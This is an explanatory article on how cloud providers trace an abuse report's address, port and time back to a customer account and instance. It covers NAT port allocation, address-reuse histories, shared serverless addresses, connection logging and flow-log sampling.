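The abuse desk now has a good report, which gives the source as 203.0.113.25, port 40112, and the time as 14:07:32 UTC on 3 November. It has to match these details to an account and an instance. Cloud providers don't publish the tools their staff use for this, but engineers at Microsoft and Google have described the networks behind those tools. To deliver packets, a cloud network has to keep track of which customer and which physical computer each address belongs to, so much of the information the abuse desk needs already exists.

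### Telling identical addresses apart

Because private addresses can repeat from one network to another, a thousand customers might each have an instance at 10.0.0.5. These instances share the provider's hardware, and two of them may run on the same host, a physical computer that runs several instances at once. A packet addressed to 10.0.0.5 could be for any of the thousand unless it also carries an identifier for the customer's network.

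Clouds solve this with encapsulation. Software on the sending host wraps the instance's packet in an outer packet, which carries the addresses of the two physical hosts and an identifier for the customer's network. The provider's routers handle only the outer packet. The receiving host removes it and passes the inner packet to the instance with the address 10.0.0.5 in that customer's network.

To address the outer packet, the sending host needs to know which physical host runs the destination instance. On AWS, it gets this from a mapping service, which translates a virtual network's ID and an IP address into a physical host, according to unofficial notes on Amazon's network by a writer who goes by l2dy. *VFP* (Firestone, 2017) describes a similar arrangement on Azure, where a directory translates "customer addresses" into "physical addresses". VFP itself is the software switch that wraps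 the packets, and Microsoft was running it on more than a million hosts by 2017.

Google's version is the closest to what an abuse desk needs. *Andromeda* (Dalton, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) says that Google's control plane tracks where every virtual machine is running and keeps an entry for each one with its private address and any external addresses. Searching those entries for 203.0.113.25 would find the instance, as long as the address hadn't been reassigned since the attack.

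The lookup also works only if customers can't forge one another's source addresses. On AWS, according to l2dy, the receiving host checks that each wrapped packet's source is valid and raises an alert if it isn't. Google's hosts add a cryptographic token to packet headers to prevent forgery inside Google's network.

### From a private address to a public one

When a packet leaves AWS for the internet, an edge device called Blackfoot removes the outer packet and swaps the private address for a public one. l2dy describes the pairing as one-to-one, so the device doesn't have to track individual connections or change the port. If 203.0.113.25 is an ordinary EC2 address, the instance itself assigned port 40112, and Amazon can find the instance from the address and the time alone.

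*Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why clouds translate addresses instead of configuring public ones on the machines. Customers can't forge a public address, the provider can change it without touching the machine, and the provider gets a central view of which addresses are in use. But an instance's logs may show only its private address, so a customer who searches them for 203.0.113.25 could find nothing.

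When several of a customer's machines share one public address, the provider also has to assign ports. *Ananta* (Patel, Bansal and colleagues, 2013) explains how Microsoft did this on Azure. Each customer service, a group of machines run as a unit, typically had one public address. Ananta had an agent program on every host, a central manager that ran as five copies in case some failed, and a set of machines called Muxes that received incoming traffic.

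Suppose that the login attack came from such a service, and that the machine responsible had the private address 10.0.0.5 and chose port 51000. The first packet would leave Azure like this:

1. The machine sends a packet from 10.0.0.5, port 51000, to 198.51.100.7, port 22.
2. The agent on its host intercepts the packet, holds it in a queue, and asks the manager for a public address and port.
3. The manager picks a free port, 40112 on 203.0.113.25. It copies the assignment to its replicas and tells the Muxes that replies to that port belong to 10.0.0.5.
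4. The manager sends the assignment to the agent.
5. The agent rewrites the packet's source as 203.0.113.25, port 40112, and sends it straight to the router.

The server's reply goes to a Mux, which uses the assignment to forward it to the right host. The agent on that host restores the private address and port and delivers the packet to the machine.

The assignment in step 3 ties the public address and port to one machine. If Microsoft saved it with its start and end times, staff could use it to answer the abuse report without examining any traffic. The assignment is likely to be correct, because replies follow it too, and an assignment to the wrong machine would have broken the attack. Azure's hosts also stopped machines from forging their private addresses.

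Waiting for the manager slows a connection down, so Microsoft had the manager assign eight consecutive ports at a time. Port 40112 is a multiple of eight, so it would probably be the first in a range assigned to 10.0.0.5 that ends at 40119. The agent could also use one port for connections to several different destinations at once. Neither shortcut makes the machine harder to identify, because only one machine holds each range at any moment.

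But the shortcuts limit what the manager can record. Patel and colleagues report that agents handled 99% of port requests without contacting it. The manager's records could therefore show that 10.0.0.5 held port 40112, but only traffic records can confirm that it connected to 198.51.100.7. The time matters too, because agents return idle ports after a while and the manager can reassign them. Since the address belongs to a single service, a lookup for the wrong time would probably find the right customer but the wrong machine.

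### Searching the history of an address

The live mappings show who has an address now, while an abuse report concerns the past. To answer it, the provider needs a history with a row for each period in which an address belonged to a particular network interface, the virtual network card that connects an instance to the network. For the invented case, part of it might look like this:

| From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Interface | Instance | Account |
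|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov, 16:20:11 | 3 Nov, 09:41:50 | Interface A | Instance A | Account A |
| 3 Nov, 10:26:03 | 3 Nov, 14:31:40 | Interface B | Instance B | Account B |
| 3 Nov, 15:12:09 | 5 Nov, 08:03:27 | Interface C | Instance C | Account C |

The abuse desk's query has three conditions:

```
address  =  203.0.113.25
from     <= 2026-11-03 14:07:32 UTC
to       >  2026-11-03 14:07:32 UTC
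```

Only the second row matches, so the attack came from instance B in account B. That instance may no longer exist by the time someone reads the report, but the row still identifies the account.

The owner's first attempt at a report gave the time as 9:07 with no time zone. If the abuse desk took that as UTC, it would blame account A. If it ignored the time and looked up the address when the report arrived that evening in New York, it would blame account C. Each query would return a real instance with a real owner, so nothing in the result would show the mistake.

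If a customer moves an Elastic IP from one instance to another, the move would create two rows with the same account, so a small error in the time could lead to the wrong instance but still the right account. The query also works only if an address belongs to one interface at a time, which isn't true of services such as Google's Cloud NAT or of many serverless platforms.

The table leaves out the physical host because an instance can move between hosts while it runs. According to Dalton and colleagues, Google pauses an instance for a median of 65 milliseconds when moving it, and the instance's connections survive. An investigator who started from the host would need a second history showing which instances it was running at the time.

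The accuracy of the history also depends on which time the provider writes in the "from" column. A change takes effect only once the provider's software has sent it to the relevant machines. Patel and colleagues measured this delay across seven Ananta installations over 24 hours and found a median of 75 milliseconds and a maximum of 200 seconds. If the provider recorded when someone requested a change, the "from" time could be more than three minutes too early.

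In early versions of Ananta, an old disk could freeze the active manager for two minutes or more, and the other copies would elect a replacement. When the disk recovered, the old manager kept operating as the active manager for a while, although the Muxes now accepted commands only from its replacement. Microsoft fixed this, but it shows why a history should come from the assignments the network actually used.

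### How often addresses change hands

Mistakes about time matter because clouds reconfigure public addresses often, even though many customers keep theirs for months. Patel and colleagues counted an average of 12,000 changes a day to the configuration of public addresses in a cluster of 1,000 machines, or one every seven seconds, with bursts of hundreds a minute. At that rate, a medium-sized Microsoft data centre of 40,000 servers would see 480,000 changes a day.

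These figures are from 2013, and most of the changes probably didn't give an address to a new customer. For example, adding a machine to an existing service counts as a change. The figures are better evidence of how much a history has to record than of how often a wrong time leads to the wrong customer.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) provides more direct evidence of reuse. Over 101 days starting in March 2021, its researchers ran more than 3 million short-lived servers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region and recorded the IP address each one received. They received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool, and got each one twice on average. Eric Pauley, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that in the worst case an address could change hands every 30 minutes (*Cloud squatters find data meant for previous tenants*, 2022).

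The 30 minutes come from the researchers' observation that AWS picks free addresses more or less at random but waits at least half an hour before reusing one. Because the choice is random, the next customer almost certainly has no connection with the last, but the delay gives some protection against inaccurate clocks. If the victim's clock was 25 minutes fast and recorded the attack at 14:32:32, the query would return no one, because Account B had released the address 52 seconds before that and nobody else could have received it until 15:01:40. As long as the clock is less than half an hour out, the query returns either the right customer or nobody.

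Time zone mistakes usually shift a timestamp by an hour or more, long enough for the address to have moved to another customer. The delay before an address is reused may also be unreliable. Researchers inferred it from outside AWS, which could change it without their knowing, and a provider can leave addresses idle only if it has some to spare. In simulations by Pauley and colleagues, once about 97% of the addresses were in use, none of the allocation methods tested could consistently leave an address idle for 30 minutes.

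An attacker can also change addresses on purpose to confuse investigators. Pauley and colleagues modelled an attacker who holds 60 addresses at a time for ten minutes each, in line with providers' limits on a single account. The attacker would use 8,640 addresses a day, including repeats. A victim would see each address only briefly, and a lookup with a time one hour too late could easily find an unrelated customer. With the correct times, though, every lookup would lead to the same account.

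Providers could make such errors less harmful by changing how they choose addresses. If a provider always reused the address that had been free the longest, the gaps between customers would generally be longer, so a lookup could tolerate a larger clock error. Pauley and colleagues propose a method that first offers customers addresses they have held before, then addresses that others held for about as long as the customer usually keeps one. They designed it to stop attackers from sampling large numbers of addresses, but it should also make a lookup for the wrong time more likely to find the right customer. But new customers would get more addresses that attackers had recently used. Major providers hadn't adopted the method when the researchers published it in 2025.

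Domains can also cause confusion when they still point to addresses their owners have given up. The 2022 experiment found 5,446 domains that could be exploited for this reason, including 105 of the 10,000 most popular. Penn State's article on the experiment gives the example of a mobile bank that gives up a server, after which the next customer at its address may receive data from the bank's users. Similarly, a lookup for a complaint about such a domain could correctly identify the customer holding the address, even though the domain belongs to an earlier holder and the customer has never heard of it.

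Repeated complaints about an address do not prove that one customer is behind them all. *Cloud Watching* found that addresses whose earlier services had appeared in search engines for internet-connected devices received seven times as many exploits as addresses without that history. A new customer who inherits one of these addresses may be more likely to be compromised and to draw complaints too.

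### What providers have published and what outsiders infer

The published sources describe how clouds deliver packets, and they say much less about how abuse desks look up past holders.

| Question | What the sources describe | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the address now? | Live mappings that the network needs to deliver traffic | That abuse staff can search them by public address |
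| Who had it at the time of the attack? | AWS labels each released address with its last customer | That providers keep a full history with times |
| Which machine had a shared port? | Ananta's manager assigned each range of ports to one machine | That Microsoft saved the assignment after the machine gave the ports back |
| Does the lookup work? | AWS sends customers notices that identify instances | How often it identifies the wrong one |

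AWS labels an IP address with its last customer, as Pauley and colleagues mention. The label lets customers recover an address they have released if nobody else has taken it, but it doesn't provide a history because the next customer's label replaces it. AWS's abuse FAQs are better evidence that it keeps records of past assignments. They say that AWS considers the IP address that was active when the reported activity occurred, which it could hardly do without such records.

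The history of address assignments should take little disk space. In one simulation by Pauley and colleagues, customers took addresses from a pool of 10 million a total of 220 million times over 100 days. If each assignment took up 100 bytes, the whole history would come to 22 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. A provider that deletes its records after a few weeks probably has reasons other than disk space, such as privacy rules.

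The closest thing to a published lookup tool is a diagnostic feature of VFP. Firestone explains that engineers can enter the details of a connection, including its addresses and ports, and see how each rule in the software switch would treat it, which helps them find faulty rules. The feature is less useful to an abuse desk because the engineer has to know which machine's connection to test, and the result depends on the current rules. VFP can also log in detail what it does to traffic, but only when someone has turned logging on.

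AWS's abuse notices are the best evidence that a working lookup exists. In its guide to compromised instances, AWS tells customers to check the notice for instance IDs, IP addresses and timestamps. The complainant could have supplied the address and time, but only AWS could have added the instance ID. The sample notice that Broadcom published also includes an account number.

A customer can partly check the result. The same guide recommends CloudTrail, which records actions taken in an AWS account, such as starting an instance. If a notice blamed instance C for the attack at 14:07:32, the customer could look up when C started. If it started after 14:07:32, AWS identified the wrong instance.

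The notices don't show how often the lookup fails. A report that AWS can't trace produces no notice, and a customer who receives a notice by mistake may tell only AWS. Only AWS could work out an error rate, and it would depend on customers to point out mistaken notices.

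## Separating machines and customers that share an address

The abuse desk could trace 203.0.113.25 to instance B because only one network interface held the address at a time. But many cloud machines have no public address of their own and send traffic through a shared one. If 203.0.113.25 were shared, its history wouldn't identify a single machine, and might not even identify a single customer.

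A company can put its machines behind a NAT gateway, a service that translates their private addresses into one or a few public ones. Those public addresses belong to the company's account, so the abuse desk can find the account from the address and the time. It needs the source port only to find the instance. But some cloud services send many customers' traffic out through the same addresses, so the address alone doesn't identify the account or the instance.

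### Which services share addresses between customers

AWS, Google and Microsoft each have services of both kinds, and the customer's settings often decide how the traffic leaves.

| Service | Who shares the public address | What the address alone identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NAT | Machines behind one customer's gateway | The account |
| Azure NAT Gateway | Machines in one subscription | The account |
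| AWS Lambda, connected to a customer's network | That customer's functions and machines | The account |
| AWS Lambda, default settings | Many customers | Neither account nor instance |
| Google App Engine and Cloud Run, default settings | Many customers | Neither |
| Azure App Service, except its isolated tier | Customers in the same deployment unit | Neither |
| Azure default outbound access | Probably several customers | Probably neither |

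AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, for customers who don't want to manage a server. According to AWS's *Giving Lambda functions access to resources in an Amazon VPC*, every function runs inside a private network that belongs to the Lambda service and can reach the internet by default. A customer can connect a function to their own virtual network. AWS explains elsewhere that the function's internet traffic then has to go through a NAT gateway, or a machine doing the same job, in the customer's network. An abuse desk can trace that gateway's address to the customer's account.

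With AWS Lambda's default settings, an outsider can't tell one customer's functions from another's. In an AWS forum thread, *aws lambda unknow url proxy server*, someone asked who was behind requests that seemed to come from Lambda. The reply said nobody on the forum could tell, because different customers' functions share addresses, and suggested contacting AWS support.

Google's App Engine, which hosts web applications, by default takes its addresses from a regional pool that all of Google's serverless services share. Google Cloud warns that two calls in a row from the same application can come from different addresses. Cloud Run, a similar service, also uses a changing pool by default, according to Google Cloud's *Static outbound IP address*. One attacking program could therefore look like several machines in the victim's log.

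Sharing also causes trouble for honest customers. *Cross-cloud applications using shared IP addresses*, a guide from the online-shop software company commercetools, says that thousands of customers share these pools and that one user's behaviour can get a whole range blocked. Google recommends that customers who scan networks with permission get a fixed address of their own, which protects other customers' reputation and makes the scanning easy to trace.

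Microsoft's App Service, another host for web applications, divides its applications into deployment units. According to Microsoft's *Inbound and outbound IP addresses in Azure App Service*, all the applications in a unit share a set of outbound addresses, and the service picks one at random for each connection. Each unit serves many customers, according to Microsoft's guide to networking features, but an outbound address should still narrow the search to one unit. Applications on the Premium V4 tier don't have a stable set of outbound addresses.

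Some customers can change their outbound addresses on purpose. Microsoft says that customers with function apps on a dedicated plan can do this by switching to another pricing tier, waiting ten minutes and switching back. An attacker could do the same after victims block the old addresses.

Azure's default outbound access is harder to classify. When a customer sets up a virtual machine without choosing how it will reach the internet, Azure can give it a public address automatically. Microsoft's *Default outbound access in Azure* says that Microsoft owns this address and can change it without notice. In *Designing Outbound Connectivity for "Private Subnets" in Azure*, alexeyn1 (2026), a cloud architect at Microsoft, wrote that the addresses came from a shared pool and that "noisy neighbors" could use up the ports. This suggests that several customers could use one address at the same time,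 although alexeyn1 doesn't quite say so.

Microsoft has turned this off by default in virtual networks created with the API version released after 31 March 2026. But existing networks keep the old behaviour, even for new machines, and customers can still choose it for new networks (aimeelittleton, 2026, *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks*). Abuse desks will probably see these addresses in reports for years.

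### Using the port to find one machine

Suppose that 203.0.113.25 belongs to one customer's Cloud NAT gateway on Google Cloud. Port numbers run from 0 to 65,535, but Cloud NAT doesn't use the first 1,024. According to Google Cloud's *IP addresses and ports*, that leaves 64,512 TCP ports on each address, and the same number for UDP. By default, Google reserves 64 ports for each machine, so one address can serve up to 1,008 machines:

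```
65,536 − 1,024  =  64,512 ports
64,512 ÷ 64     =  1,008 machines
```

Imagine, to keep things simple, that Google hands out the ports in order. The first machine gets ports 1024 to 1087, the second gets 1088 to 1151, and so on. Port 40112 then falls in the 611th block:

```
(40112 − 1024) ÷ 64  =  610.75, so 610 full blocks come before it
First port in block  =  1024 + 610 × 64  =  40064
Last port in block   =  40064 + 63       =  40127
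```

Only one machine has ports 40064 to 40127, so the port reduces 1,008 candidates to one. If the server's owner hadn't reported the port, all 1,008 would remain. In reality, Google gives each machine a random range, so its staff would need a record of which machine had which range to narrow the candidates to one.

Like Microsoft's Ananta, Cloud NAT can use one port for several destinations at once, and the port still identifies the machine. But if the machine runs many containers, which are isolated programs that can each have a private address, someone has to find out which container sent the traffic. If the gateway also serves the containers' addresses, Google reserves at least 1,024 ports per machine under fixed allocation, so one public address serves at most 63 machines.

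The project that owns a gateway may not own the machine behind it. Google lets several projects use one network, and Google Cloud's *Logs and metrics* shows a log entry in which the network belongs to one project and the machine to another. An abuse desk that identified only the gateway's owner would contact the wrong project, although both may well belong to the same company.

Azure is simpler in this respect because, according to Microsoft, an Azure NAT gateway can serve only one subscription at a time. But Azure customers can also send traffic out through a load balancer, whose default port allocation depends on how many machines share it. Microsoft lists 1,024 ports per machine for groups of up to 50, falling in steps to 32 for groups of 801 to 1,000.

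When a group grows past one of these limits, each machine gets fewer ports. For example, adding one machine to a group of 100 cuts each machine's share from 512 ports to 256. Microsoft says in an older description of the system that Azure reallocates the ports when a group crosses such a limit. An investigator who uses the current port assignments to trace an earlier attack could therefore blame the wrong machine.

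### When ports move between machines

With Google's fixed allocation, the time in a report can be wrong by several minutes and the report can still lead to the right machine. Google also offers dynamic allocation, which starts each machine with 32 ports unless the customer chooses another number. When a machine has nearly used up its ports, Google doubles its allocation, and can do so repeatedly up to a maximum set by the customer. When the machine needs fewer ports, Google takes some back and can give them to other machines behind the gateway.

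A password-guessing attack can cause some of this movement. Each simultaneous connection to the same port on the same server needs its own source port. After a connection closes, Cloud NAT normally waits 120 seconds before using that source port for the same destination again. A machine with 64 fixed ports can therefore open at most about 32 connections a minute to port 22 on 198.51.100.7. With dynamic allocation, a machine attacking faster than that would use up its ports and get more. An attacker who moves from server to server needs fewer ports, because the same source port can be used for many destinations.

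The time in the report then matters much more. As an illustration, suppose that a block of ports changes hands every ten minutes on average, at random moments. If the victim's clock could be wrong by 60 seconds in either direction, the abuse desk has to consider a window of two minutes. On average there are 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 changes in such a window, and the chance of at least one is:

```
1 − e^(−0.2)  ≈  0.18
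```

So in about 18% of cases, the block moved from one machine to another during the window, and the port alone isn't enough to identify the machine responsible. If the clock is accurate to within two seconds, the window shrinks to four seconds and the chance falls to under 1%. The time field on Google's abuse form only allows a time to the minute, which leaves a 60-second window and a chance of about 10%. The ten minutes are an assumption, and the real figure will vary with the customer's settings and how busy the machines are.

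The abuse desk can settle some of the doubtful cases if its connection records include destinations. The same five-tuple shouldn't appear again until 120 seconds after the first connection closes, so a clock error of a minute is unlikely to lead the desk to the wrong connection. Customers can shorten this wait, however, which weakens the protection.

### Inside a Lambda host

On services where customers share addresses, the abuse desk has to identify the account and the machine together. Lambda is the best-documented example. *The invisible engineering behind Lambda's network*, published in 2026 on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how traffic enters and leaves the computers that run Lambda functions.

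AWS runs each function in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. One host has network connections ready for up to 4,000 microVMs. Creating these connections one at a time had slowed the host down, so it now creates all 4,000 when it boots, which takes about three minutes. Each microVM then takes one of them.

Lambda hosts used to translate the address on each packet twice, once inside the microVM's own part of the network and again at the host's connection to the outside. To do this, the host looked up every packet in its table of open connections, which caused delays when thousands of microVMs were active at once. AWS replaced the table with a program that rewrites packets according to mappings set in advance.

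The change may affect tracing. A connection table contains much of what an abuse desk needs, and software can save each entry as it appears. The new program doesn't have to remember connections, so AWS would need to record them in some other way. Anyone who has kept the fixed mappings can still trace a translated packet back to a slot, but they would also need to know whose function was in that slot at 14:07:32, because one microVM after another can use it.

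The post doesn't cover what AWS records about these translations or how long it keeps the records. It also doesn't specify which public address the traffic finally gets, how many hosts share that address, or whether equipment beyond the host changes the port again. AWS has to know where it is running each function, so it probably has at least part of the information needed to trace the traffic. Outsiders can't tell whether AWS can connect that information to a public address and port a day later.

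AWS also lets customers directly use Lambda MicroVMs, which it designed for applications in which many users or AI agents run code. They can reach the public internet by default, according to AWS's *Networking*. The customer chooses each MicroVM's network connections when starting it and can't change them while it runs. A record of those choices would therefore show whether the traffic could have left through the customer's own network. If the default traffic uses shared addresses, as traffic from ordinary Lambda functions does, the address wouldn't show whose agent had made a connection.

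### Keeping a record of translations

Home internet providers have dealt with shared addresses for years. *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, Grundemann and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways such a provider can find the customer behind an address and port. Cloud providers can choose among the same three.

The provider can log every connection. Google offers customers such a log for Cloud NAT, as an option. Each entry gives the machine's name, its private address and port, the public address and port, the destination, the protocol and the time. For the invented case, the important parts of an entry might be:

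```
Time:         2026-11-03 14:07:32 UTC
Machine:      vm-611
Private:      10.0.0.5, port 51000
Public:       203.0.113.25, port 40112
Destination:  198.51.100.7, port 22
Protocol:     TCP
```

An entry like this identifies the machine that sent the reported traffic. It can also help when the report has no source port, because the destination and time are enough to find the machine if it was the only one behind the gateway connected to 198.51.100.7 at that moment. This works well for a small private server and badly for a popular website, which hundreds of the customer's machines might contact in the same second.

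A matching log entry is strong evidence against a machine, but the log may be incomplete. Google limits each machine to between 50 and 100 entries a second for each of its virtual processors. A machine with two virtual processors can therefore produce at most 200 entries a second, so if it opened 1,000 connections a second, at least 80% would go unrecorded. Events that the customer has chosen not to log still count towards the limit, so a burst of failed connections can keep successful ones from being recorded. Google tells customers not to treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

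The other problem is the amount of data. Donley and colleagues measured log entries of about 150 bytes, and American internet providers told them that a household made about 33,000 connections a day, which comes to roughly 5 megabytes per household per day. A provider with a million customers would collect 1.8 petabytes a year before compression, which typically shrinks the data to a half or a third. Searching that much data delays the answer to an abuse report. A log with destinations also lists every server that each customer has contacted, which is a good reason not to keep it for long.

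The provider can save most of that space by giving each machine a block of ports and logging only when a block is reassigned. Ananta assigned ports in blocks, and Google's dynamic allocation does too. Like Ananta's records, a block log shows which machine held a port but not where the traffic went, and it is almost useless without the port number.

Donley and colleagues prefer a formula that assigns ports to private addresses in a fixed way, so the provider can calculate which customer used a port without logging connections. In their example, 14 customers share one public address and get 4,032 ports each, starting at port 1024. Port 40112 would belong to the tenth customer, who has ports 37312 to 41343.

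Some customers need more than their share of ports, so the example reserves 8,064 ports for them. When a customer runs out, the provider assigns extra ports in blocks of 100 and logs each block. The provider would need that log to trace an abuse report about port 58204, but could trace one about port 2001 with the formula alone. It could omit the extra ports and their log, but some connections would then fail for the heaviest users.

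The formula works only if the provider knows what settings were in use on 3 November. Donley and colleagues want the equipment to record its settings whenever they change, and preferably once a day as well. The formula gives only a private address, so the provider also has to check who had that address at the time. This second lookup is more likely to go wrong in a cloud, where machines come and go much faster than households change internet providers.

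The table shows the difference in volume for a single address with 1,008 machines. It assumes that each machine makes as many connections as one of those American households, each port block is reassigned every ten minutes, and each log entry takes 150 bytes. Real cloud machines may be far busier or almost idle.

| Method | What the provider saves | Data per day | Can it find the machine without the port? |
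|---|---|---|---|
| Log of every connection | Each translation, with its destination | About 5 gigabytes | Often |
| Log of port blocks | Each change of holder | About 22 megabytes | No |
| Fixed formula | The settings, daily and after changes | Under a kilobyte | No |

The block log looks like the most sensible minimum for a cloud. It is small enough to keep for months, covers machines that open connections too fast for a detailed log, and lets machines share ports flexibly. However, it depends on victims recording the source port, as RFC 6302 recommends. A detailed log kept for a few days could help with reports that arrive quickly but lack the port.

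The customer may have the only detailed record. Google sends NAT logs to the customer's logging service if the customer has turned logging on. For a standard Azure NAT gateway, Microsoft points customers to the flow logs of their virtual network. Google and Microsoft may have internal records of port assignments, but their customer guides do not describe them.

A Google customer who never turned on logging can still use Cloud NAT's measurements to narrow the search. Every 60 seconds, Cloud NAT counts each machine's new connections and records the most connections it has open to any one destination. Google keeps these measurements for six weeks. They don't include the destination's address, so the customer can't use them to prove which machine attacked 198.51.100.7. But if one machine out of 1,008 suddenly opened thousands of connections just after two o'clock on 3 November, the customer would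 know to investigate that machine first, provided they checked before the measurements expired around 15 December.

### When the customer runs the relay

Sometimes the provider's records lead to the correct instance, but the attack came through it from somewhere else. For example, a VPN company may rent a cloud machine to relay its subscribers' traffic. If that machine's address is 203.0.113.25, the provider can find the account and the instance with an ordinary lookup. But the provider can't use port 40112 to identify the subscriber, because the VPN software assigned the port and the provider doesn't know who was using it.

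Like the provider of a shared address, the VPN company needs the port, the time and its own record of translations to identify the subscriber. If the provider tells the company only that someone complained about its address, the company may be unable to tell which of a thousand subscribers was responsible. The provider should therefore pass on the full five-tuple and the exact time.

A proxy makes the trace harder because it accepts the user's connection and opens a second one to the destination, rather than simply translating the first. The two connections have different addresses and ports, so the five-tuple that the victim reported won't appear in records of the first. Only the proxy's log links them directly. Without that log, an investigator could compare the timing and size of the connections, but this gets harder when many people use the proxy at once.

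The relay and the machine behind it can also belong to different providers. QuotaGuard sells fixed outbound addresses to companies whose programs run on services such as Cloud Run. A customer changes one setting to send its requests through QuotaGuard's proxy, and the requests then come from one of two addresses. This lets businesses connect to partners that accept connections only from known addresses.

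Suppose someone uses such a proxy for the login attack, and 203.0.113.25 is one of its two addresses. Google, which hosts the program that connects through the proxy, can't find the attack by searching for the victim's address, 198.51.100.7, because its records show only a connection to the proxy. To identify the machine, Google would need the proxy company to supply the time and details of that connection. If the proxy company kept no log, the trace would probably end there.

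## Searching traffic records for the machine responsible

Every trace so far has started with a victim who noticed an attack and reported it. A provider can also start from the other end of a connection. If it learns that a criminal runs a C2 server at 192.0.2.80 (another address reserved for examples), it can search its records for customers' machines that have been in contact with that address:

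```
remote address  =  192.0.2.80
remote port     =  443
time            =  1 to 5 November 2026
return          =  every customer machine that exchanged packets with it
```

Searching for traffic to known command-and-control (C2) servers can turn up many infected machines, including some that haven't attacked anyone yet. Tom Scholl said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that AWS looks for traffic between its network and these servers, blocks it, and has its trust and safety team contact the customer. A provider needs connection records and a reliable list of C2 addresses to do this.

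### Where flow records come from

A provider can make flow records on the host, at a gateway, or on the routers that carry many customers' traffic.

| Where | What the record identifies | What the provider still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The instance | Nothing more, unless the instance relays traffic for others |
| NAT gateway | The private address, and often the public address and port | The history of the private address |
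| Network edge | The public address and port | The history of the address, and of the port if machines share it |

Google samples the packets each virtual machine sends and receives and groups them by five-tuple, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*. It also samples packets that pass through VPN tunnels and dedicated links to a customer's other sites. If the traffic came from a machine at the far end of one of these connections, the record can include details of the gateway, according to Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records*. The customer has to continue the search from there.

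Microsoft samples traffic at Azure's core routers. Samples from one router can cover many customers, but the samples may capture packets only after the network has translated their addresses. In that case, Microsoft has to look up who held the public address and port at the time, as it would for an abuse report.

Google's flow logs, like Cloud NAT's, go to the customer, and only if the customer has turned them on. They expire after 30 days by default, so a customer who learned on 5 December that 192.0.2.80 was a C2 server could no longer use them to check which machines had contacted it on 3 November. Google's own staff may have other records.

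### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption barely affects flow records because they leave out the content of the traffic. Slack builds its flow records entirely from packet headers, according to its engineer Steve Dodd in *Network Flow Data in the Cloud*.

A firewall that examines the packets themselves can reveal a little more. Most encrypted web connections use a protocol called TLS, and a program opening one usually sends the server's name before encryption begins. AWS's *Real-time malware defense* describes firewall rules that check this name, and others that identify C2 software by distinctive details of its encrypted connections. An attacker can evade the name check by connecting to an IP address without giving a name, or by giving the name of a legitimate site on the same hosting service.

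Tunnels hide more than ordinary encryption does. Slack's machines communicate through Nebula, which encapsulates packets much as a cloud's own network does. Dodd notes that the cloud vendor's logs cover only the outer packets, while Slack's own records include the inner ones. Similarly, if an infected machine reached 192.0.2.80 through another company's VPN, its cloud provider would find nothing when searching for that address.

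### How sampling misses quiet traffic

A large network carries too many packets to record them all, so many networks record only a sample. If a network records one packet in N at random, it has a 1 − 1/N chance of missing any particular packet. To miss a whole flow of n packets, it has to miss every one of them, so the chance of recording at least one is:

```
P  =  1 − (1 − 1/N)^n
```

At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 packets, a flow of 100 packets has a 9.5% chance of appearing in the records, and a flow of 3,000 packets has a 95% chance.

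Google's sampling rate depends on how busy the physical host is. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, explain that Google might record every packet on a quiet host and one in 1,000 on a host with very heavy traffic. They don't list typical rates, but they do give the error in Google's packet counts as roughly 196 ÷ √c percent, where c is the number of packets sampled. On a host at the 99th percentile, the error for 10,000 packets is 34%, which is enough to work out the rate:

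```
34  =  196 ÷ √c,  so c ≈ 33 sampled packets
10,000 ÷ 33      ≈  1 packet in 300
```

The same calculation gives about one packet in 13 for the median host. These rates lead to very different chances of finding a connection:

| Packets in the connection | Median host (1 in 13) | 99th percentile (1 in 300) | Extremely busy host (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 28% | 9.5% |
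| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

On most of Google's hosts, sampling misses only very small connections. But an investigator looking for a C2 server's victims may want those connections, because infected machines use very little traffic to check for commands.

Suppose malware on an extremely busy host exchanges ten packets every hour with a server at 192.0.2.80. The chance of catching it is 21% after a day, 81% after a week, and over 99.9% after 30 days. Regular contact will eventually expose the machine if the provider keeps its records and the server stays at one address. If the operator moves the server every day, the provider must learn all seven addresses used in a week to have the same 81% chance. A machine that contacts the server once for instructions and then runs without it will probably escape detection.

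Password guessing is easier to find. If one failed login takes 30 packets, the connection in the victim's report has only a 3% chance of being in that host's records. But a thousand attempts would produce 30,000 packets, and the records would almost certainly include some of them. An abuse desk that can't find the reported five-tuple should therefore search for any traffic to port 22 on 198.51.100.7 around that time.

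Customers can unknowingly reduce their chances of finding a connection further. Google lets them discard some of the log entries left after the first round of sampling, and one of its two ways of setting up the logs keeps only half of those entries by default. With that default, a short connection that produces a single entry has at most a 50% chance of appearing in the logs, even on a quiet host.

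The packet counts also need care, because Google scales them up to account for packets it didn't record. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, one recorded packet becomes an estimate of 1,000, so an entry that looks like a substantial exchange could come from a handful of packets.

### MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys

AWS uses a network of decoys called MadPot to find C2 servers. The decoys imitate vulnerable servers, databases and other systems. According to AWS's 2023 account, scanners find a new decoy within about 90 seconds, and the first attempt to break in follows about three minutes later on average.

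In 2023, MadPot recorded more than 100 million probes and other possible threats a day. About 500,000 of them, or 0.5%, went far enough for AWS to classify them as malicious. The low share isn't surprising, since researchers and search engines for internet-connected devices also scan every address they can reach.

AWS owns the decoys, so it can record everything an attacker sends, including content that flow records leave out. This helped it track Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored espionage group. AWS noticed an unusual signature in something the group had sent to a decoy. It searched years of stored MadPot data and found the same signature in requests that had seemed harmless, going back to August 2021. The search led AWS to other addresses the group had used recently.

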